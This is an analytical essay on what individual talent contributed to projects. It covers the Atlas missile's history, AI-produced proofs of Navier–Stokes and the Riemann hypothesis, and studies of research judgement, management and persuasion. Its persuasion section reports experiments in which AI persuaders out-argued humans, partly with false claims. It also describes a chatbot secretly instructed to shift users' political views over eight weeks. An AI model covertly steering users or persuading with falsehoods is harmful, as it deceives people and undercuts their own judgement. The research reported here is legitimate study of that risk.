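The first Atlas failed shortly after launch on June 11, 1957. A later one flew the full range in August 1958, and the Atlas entered service at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in September 1959. That was 66 months after Talbott's order and a year later than Gardner had hoped.

Earlier forecasts suggest a large saving:

| Forecast | Expected | Actual | Apparent saving |
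|---|---|---|---|
| Convair's date for a prototype | 1962 at the earliest | first launch, June 1957 | at least 4½ years |
| Air Force plan in 1953, as Augenstein described it | about 1965 | in service, September 1959 | about 5 years |
| Von Neumann's committee | 1960 to 1962 | in service, September 1959 | a few months to 2½ years |

The two larger figures compare Atlas with a programme that had little money and expected a heavier warhead. The Air Force would probably have revised that programme after the bomb tests of spring 1954, whoever had advised it. Kistiakowsky also wrote, in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, that technical progress had been faster than anyone anticipated in 1953 and 1954. Part of the apparent saving may therefore be due only to overly pessimistic forecasts.

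Comparing Atlas with other weapons gives a rough idea of what the management contributed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, weapons had previously taken eight to ten years to develop, while Schriever's division put the shorter-range Thor missile into service in three and a half. If Atlas had taken eight to ten years from March 1954, it would have arrived between 1962 and 1964, two and a half to four and a half years later than it did.

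The Soviet programme makes this estimate look too high. The R-7 first flew successfully on August 21, 1957, 39 months after its approval, while Atlas took 45 months. Both missiles entered service in 1959. Korolev's team therefore worked at least as fast without Gardner, Schriever or Ramo-Wooldridge. But the R-7 was a poor weapon. Sakharov had greatly overestimated the weight of the bomb, so the rocket was huge and needed a gigantic launch pad, and the Soviet Union built only six. Its dummy warhead also broke up on the August flight, because Soviet engineers had not yet realised how important a blunt nose was.

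Sputnik's launch in October 1957 helps to set an upper limit on the time that von Neumann, Gardner and Schriever saved. If the United States had started in earnest only then and taken the same 66 months, Atlas would have entered service in April 1963, about three and a half years later than it did. The slower programme would have made some progress before then, so one to three years is a more plausible estimate for the three men together.

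Von Neumann's contribution was probably smaller. Without him, Gardner could still have used Augenstein's report and the tests of spring 1954, so the delay might have been less than a year. Gainor considers him arguably more important than Gardner or Quarles, because he convinced the two men who became the missile's champions. But Teller had made the same forecast at the same meeting, and somebody still had to turn it into a funded programme.

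Historians also disagree about how much the new officials mattered. Edmund Beard blamed the earlier delays on Air Force resistance and credited the Eisenhower administration's changes. Gainor argues that the programme could have begun without a new administration, but that it could not have begun in the mid-1950s without the hydrogen bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force’s Ballistic Missile Program* supports him, reporting that "we were energized by technology and not by intelligence data". Light bombs probably made some American missile programme likely within a few years, and Gardner and Schriever affected how soon it started and how fast it progressed.

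### Reputation earned by intelligence

Augenstein comes closest to being an equally able adviser without von Neumann's fame. He reached much the same conclusion and presented it to top Air Force officers in December 1953, but the order came only after both his report and von Neumann's had arrived, so it is impossible to tell whether his alone would have been enough. He was also well placed for someone unknown, because RAND worked for the Air Force and could get him a hearing.

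Vannevar Bush's great reputation lent weight to the case against the missile. Time's *A Decade of Deadly Birds* (1964) quotes him as saying in December 1945 that nobody in the world knew how to build an accurate intercontinental rocket, and that he wished Americans would "leave that out of their thinking". The magazine blames arguments like his for the Air Force's late start. Bush was right about the technology of 1945, but he had little basis for predicting that the problem would stay unsolved for "a very long period of time". Officials who trusted famous scientists could therefore get bad advice as well as good. Von Neumann's advice was good because he understood the new bombs.

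Von Neumann's reputation is hard to separate from his intelligence, because he earned it through decades of mathematics and years of weapons work. The order of events helps a little. By 1953 he already had the reputation, and the forecast he gave the Air Force was one that Teller could also make and Schriever could grasp from a talk, so being even more intelligent that year would probably have added little. But without the earlier work, Schriever and Gardner would have had no reason to visit him in Princeton. Secrecy probably strengthened his position too, because most Air Force officers could not examine the bomb designs themselves and had to decide whom to trust.

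## AI systems in mathematics and research: insight and calculation supplied by machine

Air Force officers had to take von Neumann's forecast largely on trust. In 2026 mathematicians heard claims that were harder to believe, but they could check them by computer. On September 8 the AI company OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. AI systems did most of the work on both:

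| | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the problem | OpenAI staff, after hearing a rumour | Alpöge |
| Had the guiding idea | two mathematicians in Madrid, then AI agents | Alpöge, then Claude, Anthropic's AI model |
| Did the volume of work | about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours | Claude |
| Paid | OpenAI, several million dollars | presumably Anthropic |
| Checked | a computer, after another OpenAI model had translated the proof | computers run by dozens of volunteers |

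Neither project needed much advocacy, because the people who wanted the work done already had the machines. In experiments, though, AI systems have been very persuasive.

### Ten thousand agents and an existing strategy

The Navier–Stokes question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Some versions of the problem allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid.

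OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard a rumour on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since August 28, and they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. Agents did the work. These are copies of a model that can run code, look things up and message each other. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found a blow-up.

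The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from the other problems, gave them the Euler result, and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution on September 5. The agents had sent 2.7 million messages about the problem and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The staff's part was mainly project management and resembled what Feynman's operators did when they rearranged the work between their machines.

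Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the original idea behind the approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis and his later work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They built an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, whose sum blew up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force they needed was not smooth. Most specialists were pursuing a different method that relied on computer simulation. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

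The agents still had to find the missing step. In their solution, several terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. Finding this solution took conceptual insight as well as calculation, though much less than starting from nothing would have.

The nearest rivals were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. In August they had used several AI models to prove a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. When they released that result, Terence Tao wrote in his blog post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that mathematicians now widely expected the same to be possible for Navier–Stokes. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on November 20 the pair announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's, one that needed no outside force.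 That was eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents finished. The pair could read OpenAI's proof by then, which may have helped them, but they were also solving a harder version of the problem. The millions of dollars OpenAI spent therefore probably brought a solution forward by a few months at most.

### The dispute over the method

Buckmaster thought OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying to approach the Millennium problem with a smooth external force. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI's researchers first told them that the result had needed very little human input, and Buckmaster learned only in later conversations that a whole team had worked on it. He said that he had not seen the proof, did not know whether OpenAI had used his data, and was not accusing anyone.

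OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort and recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and points out that its own Euler result has no such force. It first conceded that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have contributed slightly to its models. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the preceding two months. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, found no evidence that the model was trained on the pair's private work.

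The choice of route is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their strategy, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI had assigned separate groups to every version of the problem, with and without a force. The two-month statement matters more, because the pair made their breakthrough on the Euler equations on August 15, well within that period. If the statement is accurate, their most valuable idea could not have reached the model through training, although some older drafts might have.

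Nobody disputes that the rumour led OpenAI to think the problem might be within reach, much as the Mike explosion showed Soviet physicists that a large hydrogen bomb was possible. The rumour was wrong, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet solved any Millennium problem.

### Alpöge and Claude

The Riemann hypothesis states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If true, this would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

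Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example starts from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a related version of the hypothesis. The argument depends on multiplicity, which roughly means counting the same zero several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude proposed imitating it with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, √X links long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected that detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

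Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so he had a reason to praise it, but he was also giving up credit for the most famous proof in mathematics. If his account is right, the machine supplied much of the conceptual insight as well as the calculation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still singles this out as a recent AI result that seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

An earlier attempt gives a rough idea of what the guide added. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, though it improved a longstanding bound on the fraction of zeros that lie on the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.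 So an Anthropic employee with access to a strong model was not enough in August. But the models may have improved by November, and Alpöge could use newer mathematics. His timeline begins on October 6 with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends 41 days later.

His other results suggest that his success was not luck. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July he used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In August, besides the Euler result with Buckmaster, he announced a solution to a well-known problem about the six-dimensional sphere. He also worked at Anthropic, which presumably gave him models and computing time that few mathematicians could get. Some of his colleagues must have had similar access, so his job alone cannot explain his results, but an equally able mathematician outside the company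 might have had to wait for the models to go on sale.

Given the pace of AI progress, the proof seems more likely to have been delayed by months than by many years without Alpöge, though this is a guess. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, which would suggest that he brought it forward by years. But as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s, so their estimates were trailing well behind the technology. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that on October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, including one on a weaker relative of the hypothesis.

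Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a similar test for assigning credit. Evaluators would subtract everything that standard AI tools could have reproduced, even if a person did it by hand, and credit the person with what is left. That might include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a new concept. Alpöge would probably get credit for the choice of problem and the early steering. The same work would earn less credit as the tools improved.

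### Proofs that need little trust in their author

Alpöge published a four-page note instead of a paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones and a few basic axioms. Anyone who trusts the kernel and understands the final statement can accept the theorem without trusting or even reading the rest of the code.

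Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The volunteers had checked four things:

1. The library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
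3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the library's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers by different programmers accepted it, and two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The first check matters because Lean can confirm a proof of the wrong statement. The last check guards against a fault in the kernel. Separately, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and had a second kernel check the roughly 1.5 million declarations the theorems depend on, with no errors.

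Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking an important proof normally takes months. A mathematician's reputation often decides whether anyone starts. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge was a respected number theorist, but his reputation would have done little to get this claim checked. One expert told Quanta Magazine that his note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Whittle's investors needed Tizard's letter because they had no equivalent of the Lean check for an engine.

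Reputation may still have affected how quickly the checking began, since the volunteers had to find computers that could handle 17 million lines. An unknown mathematician might have waited longer for their help, but the kernel's result would have been the same.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to calling the result a proof at all, arguing that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's readable guide had reached 265 pages by November 22 but still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove. By November 25 there was a Lean version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which should make the argument easier to study.

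Mathematicians do want more than a verdict on whether the hypothesis is true, but anyone who needs only the verdict can now rely on it. Understanding has therefore become a separate job that can come later. David Holmes, one of the mathematicians behind a declaration on AI and authorship, told Quanta Magazine that authorship had always "bundled together a lot of things", such as having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility and answering questions. He thinks a language model cannot do all of them.

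### Why a drug takes longer

Most technologies have no equivalent of Lean. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company reported that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually precedes approval, received the drug on September 9. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

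OpenAI's agents had found their solution four days earlier, and another of the company's models took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. By the critical path formula, even an AI that could design a perfect drug instantly would not shorten rentosertib's remaining wait, because the design is already finished. Patients must take the drug long enough to show whether it helps, and then regulators must judge the results. Testing similarly held up Whittle's engine during the 49 months between its first run and its first flight. A more intelligent drug designer could still save time by choosing drugs less likely to fail, so that fewer trials are wasted.

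In mathematics, by contrast, thinking takes nearly all the time. The 2026 proofs are therefore good evidence of what AI can do for insight and calculation, but poor evidence of how quickly it could deliver an engine or a medicine.

### Judging which research to do

Two studies of AI models' judgement about research had very different results. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in programming skill could not affect the score. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts, needing about 43% as much experimental computing to make the same progress. This efficiency had doubled roughly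 every three months since December 2025, so models had probably caught up with the best experts less than four months earlier.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested a different kind of judgement in *TASTE* (2026). They asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models performed at about chance and one did worse.

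With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. Coin tosses would match the experts on 60% of the pairs about one time in 26, and the August score came from the best of several models. The rerun is therefore weak evidence that models had got worse, but neither round suggests that they were good at the task. The experts' choices may also be wrong, since humans matched them only about three-quarters of the time.

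The two results are compatible because in TasteVal a model could run an experiment, see that an idea had failed and try another, while in TASTE it had to judge proposals before anyone had results. Vannevar Bush in 1941, and the Air Ministry when it first heard from Whittle, faced a choice more like the one in TASTE.

### Managing agents

Some projects need little new insight but a great deal of organised work. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Dozens of Anthropic's agents, directed by one researcher, had already translated the proof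 of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

These projects suited large teams because the published proofs already divided the work into parts, and Lean could check each part as soon as an agent finished it. Managers therefore spent less time checking work than Rickover did with his contractors, but they still chose the goal and directed the agents.

Ordinary AI development seems to need more supervision. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, and its internal index of model ability was rising at a steady rate. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building successor models was a major factor in recent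 gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Progress can stay steady even if AI writes most of the code. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI reduces this to zero, the project goes at most 1.7 times as fast by the critical path formula, and less if people spend extra time checking the code. The October figures are better evidence about speed than an executive's remark, but they may have been out of date when he made it.

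### Abler models, more copies and more computing

Organisations can get more from AI by using a more intelligent model, running more copies of it or buying more computing power. OpenAI did all three at once in its work on Navier–Stokes, so the result cannot show which change mattered most. It used a new model, ran about a hundred times as many agents as on the Euler problem, and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

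A simple calculation helps to separate the first two. If each of n independent attempts has a probability q of finding a proof, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in 10,000, then 10,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A model ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt needs only 1,000 attempts for the same chance. If the model can't produce the necessary idea, q is zero and no number of copies will help. Real agents can raise their chances by sharing results, but copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things, so adding more helps less.

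The same limit applies to judgement. If 25 copies each had an independent 60% chance of picking the better of two proposals, a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time. But copies that shared a mistaken preference would outvote the ones that were right, and voting would not improve the accuracy of a model that does no better than a coin toss.

Extra computing power can be used for training, running more copies of a model or running more experiments. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to extra computing power and organisational investment. TasteVal comes closest to measuring judgement separately from computing power, because it compares progress for the same amount of experimental computing. By its figures, Claude Opus 5.5 could learn as much from 100 machines as the best human experts could from 230.

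## How each kind of contribution varies with measured ability

TasteVal compared AI models with human experts. Psychologists and economists have more often compared people with one another, by testing a group and seeing what the higher scorers achieve. In these studies, the link with ability is fairly clear for insight, weaker for management, and mostly indirect for advocacy and persistence. There is little need to study calculation this way, because projects have been able to order it from suppliers since the 1940s.

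### Insight: gifted children and olympiad contestants

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project, has followed more than 5,000 people who did exceptionally well in tests as children. Members of its ablest group scored at least 700 on the mathematics part or 630 on the verbal part of the SAT, a university entrance test, before they were 13, which put them in the top 0.01% for their age. The blog post *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), written by a participant, quotes results for two of the groups four decades on. In these groups, 4.1% of people had earned tenure at a major research university, and the two groups together had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents. These figures do not separate the highest scorers from the rest, so they cannot show whether extra ability still helps people who are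 already exceptional.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, offers a better test. Contestants try six difficult problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and recorded their doctorates, publications and honours. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 11. About two-thirds of people usually score within one standard deviation of the average.

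| Achievement | Share of all contestants | Increase per olympiad point | Increase per 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1 percentage point | 11 percentage points |
| Invited speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics | 0.2% | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Scoring eleven more points at the olympiad raises the chance of earning a doctorate by half the average rate, of speaking at the Congress by about the whole average rate, and of winning a Fields Medal by more than one and a half times the average rate. So the score matters proportionally more for rarer achievements. The Fields Medal figure is uncertain because only about nine of the 4,710 people studied (0.2%) won one. But Agarwal and Gaule also found that points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier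 ones. An olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department.

Solving olympiad problems differs from having research insights because the problems have known solutions and contestants have very little time, while a researcher may spend years choosing a question or inventing a concept. A high score might also raise a student's confidence or help them get into a better university, as Agarwal and Gaule's *Online Appendix* (2020) acknowledges. In that case, early success would lead to later success even if talent had little to do with research. Comparing students just above and just below the cut-off for a medal would test the effect of the medal, not of the score.

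Contestants from poorer countries achieved less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Agarwal and Gaule report that those from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations, but these figures are differences in logarithms, equivalent to reductions of about 29% and 43%. Contestants from low-income countries were also about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate. By the study's figures, coming from a low-income country had about the same effect on all three outcomes as scoring 12 to 14 points lower, which is more than a standard deviation.

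Weaker universities and a greater need for well-paid work could explain much of this. Contestants from poorer countries may also have trained harder for the olympiad, so that the same score reflected less ability, or entered mainly to win a university place. Agarwal and Gaule could not tell these explanations apart, but they did not find that medallists from low-income countries were any more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. The results suggest that insight keeps growing with ability even among the very able, provided they get the chance to do research.

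### Management: choosing managers by lottery

Managers are hard to compare because firms do not assign them at random, and a manager with good results may have had good staff. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with 555 people in Britain that addressed this problem by having each manager lead four randomly chosen teams of two workers. Each team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. Its result was the lowest of its three scores, so extra work on the other two types gained nothing, much like speeding up a step that is not on a project's critical path. The manager decided who worked on what, but had to ask the workers which type was lagging.

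Controlling for how well everyone solved such problems alone, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's result by 0.22 standard deviations. Good managers tracked bottlenecks, gave people tasks that suited them and kept them motivated. They also made about half as many monitoring errors as other managers.

Among the 90 managers chosen by lottery, a manager's contribution had a correlation of 0.22 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Intelligence therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation (0.22 squared). The true link is probably stronger, because four short sessions give only a rough measure of a manager. But with so few managers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.41. A test of economic decision-making, which measures how well people allocate resources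 when many things compete for their attention, predicted success about as well as fluid intelligence did, but skill at reading emotions did not.

The same researchers then studied 94 grocery store managers at a large South American retailer and found no detectable link between fluid intelligence and performance. The estimate was −0.03 standard deviations of performance for each standard deviation of intelligence, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way. Economic decision-making still predicted performance, with an estimate of 0.19. The two studies' results for intelligence are compatible, since a weak link of about 0.1 would fit both. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, named fluid intelligence as a predictor of good management, but the abstract of the journal article, *How do you identify a good manager?* (2026), mentions only economic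 decision-making.

In half of the laboratory sessions, the researchers gave the manager's job to the people who most wanted it. Their teams did about 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, although the difference was only borderline significant. The volunteers tended to be overconfident, especially about their social skills. Wanting the job is poor evidence of ability, but it is hardly disqualifying, since Rickover wanted his at least as badly as Teller wanted to direct the Mike project.

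### Why very intelligent leaders may get worse ratings

Colleagues' opinions of a leader also correlate only modestly with the leader's intelligence. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, cite a 2004 review by Judge, Colbert and Ilies that put the correlation at 0.17. They suspected that this average hid a stronger relation that changed direction. They gave a 12-minute intelligence test to middle managers, mostly from multinational companies, and collected ratings from an average of nearly eight colleagues per manager. For the 171 managers with complete data, ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 (the population average is 100, with a standard deviation of 15) and then fell.

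Simonton had predicted something like this in 1985. He assumed that people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, and that anybody more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. Suppose the leader is z standard deviations above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of the group below the leader. The leader's support is then

[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

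where the first bracket is the share who are less intelligent than the leader but can still follow, and the second is the share of potential critics. If intelligence in the group follows a normal distribution, this is greatest when z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2.

| Leader's distance above the group's average | Can follow | Potential critics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 34% | 50% | −16% |
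| 1.2 | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| 2 | 14% | 2% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

On this theory, ratings fall because the leader is too far above the group in intelligence, not because intelligence makes people worse at leading. The ideal leader is about 18 IQ points above the group's average, whatever that average is. The machine operators at Los Alamos were unusually able, so they should have accepted a much cleverer supervisor than an ordinary office would. Antonakis and colleagues assumed that the managers' staff had an average IQ of about 106, which put the predicted peak at 124. They observed a peak of 120, and chance could explain the difference. But they did not test the staff, so they did not measure the gap between managers and staff.

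The evidence for the decline also comes from few people. If the managers' scores followed a normal distribution, only about 40 of the 171 were above the peak, and only about ten had an IQ above 128, where the fitted curve was clearly falling. The researchers used a quadratic curve, which always has a turning point, so ratings that levelled off without falling could have produced a similar result. The finding held up under several checks for unusual cases, but a larger study could still change it.

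Ratings of a manager can also differ from the manager's results. Antonakis and colleagues expected intelligence to matter more for objective performance, and they pointed to American presidents, whose estimated intelligence correlates at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance. But people who estimate a dead president's intelligence may already know how well the presidency went, which could bias their estimates. Still, a very intelligent manager could easily make better decisions and get worse ratings for them. How much this slowed the work would depend on whether the manager had to persuade the staff or only instruct them.

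### Advocacy: more facts per minute

The best recent measurements of persuasion come from tests of AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The persuaders included debating champions, who helped choose the topics and could win a bonus of up to £1,000. The shifts below are in percentage points, relative to a non-political chat.

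| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | about 13.9 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar speeds and lengths, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation also closely predicted its effect, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. The AI's advantage over the best debaters therefore seems to come more from producing more text faster than from greater intelligence.

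Ability still mattered, since even the slowed-down AI matched debaters who had competed at the top international level and spent about 16 paid hours preparing. A less capable system could produce text just as fast without finding relevant facts. Skilled people also did better than random people, but the researchers did not test their intelligence, and the tournament winners and debaters had more practice and larger rewards as well as more talent.

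Comparing one AI model with another gives weaker evidence. In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinion on universal basic income by 0.82 standard deviations, and one with DeepSeek V3.2 moved it by 0.56. Both estimates are imprecise, and the models differ in many ways besides ability. The paper also quotes Hackenburg, Tappin and others (2025), who concluded that more capable systems may persuade better under controlled conditions, but warned that it was unclear how many people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot without being paid.

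Velez and colleagues tested this in their main experiment. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open conversation at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If the question had been a ballot measure, the secret campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%.

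Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned. Even the people it reached moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is a much weaker argument than a whole discussion. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it. A more skilful persuader might have made better use of each opening, but could not have created many more without making its aim obvious.

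### From strangers to ministers

An official deciding whether to fund an engine or a bomb differs in several ways from a stranger in an online experiment. The participants in both studies had agreed to take part for money, whereas Szilard needed Einstein's signature and Sachs's acquaintance with Roosevelt before he could make his case. Much of an advocate's work in the historical cases was getting a hearing, which the experiments don't measure.

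An official also has advisers who know the subject and can check the facts. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from 7.0 to 5.4 percentage points as participants' knowledge of the issue increased. A flood of claims, some of them false, would probably be even less persuasive to a ministry's technical staff. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum persuaded British scientists with one new estimate, which they could examine themselves.

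On the other hand, an advocate may need to persuade an official only once. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. This decline would matter a lot in an election campaign, but less to someone who, like Bush in 1940, gets the President's approval during a meeting. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. If officials responded the same way, a more able advocate would be valuable.

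The fourth experiment suggests that the effect extends beyond opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers who knew the cause. But a minister has far more at stake than a small bonus, namely a department's budget and perhaps a career, and also has advisers and rival proposals to consider. All of this makes a minister harder to persuade than a participant, so the laboratory figures are best read as an upper limit on what skill with words could achieve in a ministry.

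### Persistence: hard to measure and not always useful

None of these studies measured whether people keep working on an idea after officials have refused it. The closest trait they covered was self-reported conscientiousness, which did not correlate with success among the managers chosen by lottery in the study by Weidmann and colleagues, and had only weak effects on the ratings collected by Antonakis and colleagues. But being organised and hard-working for an afternoon has little to do with continuing for five years without support.

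A proper experiment would require rejecting good ideas at random and then waiting years to see who gave up. The historical record is a poor substitute because it mostly covers people whose ideas worked. Szilard's years of work on the chain reaction look like foresight because chemists in Berlin discovered fission. Without that discovery, he would probably be seen as an inventor who wasted his time on beryllium.

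Persistence may not be an ability at all. Whittle regained his only when other people offered to help. Similarly, olympiad contestants from poorer countries were less likely to stay in mathematics than those from richer countries with the same scores. Temperament, a secure salary and a few supporters may therefore matter more to persistence than intelligence does.

Intelligence might help people judge when persistence is worthwhile. A more intelligent person in Teller's place might have dropped the Super sooner and kept looking for a hydrogen bomb that worked. If so, greater intelligence would make persistence more productive without making people more persistent, and would sometimes make them give up earlier.

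### Minds outside the human range

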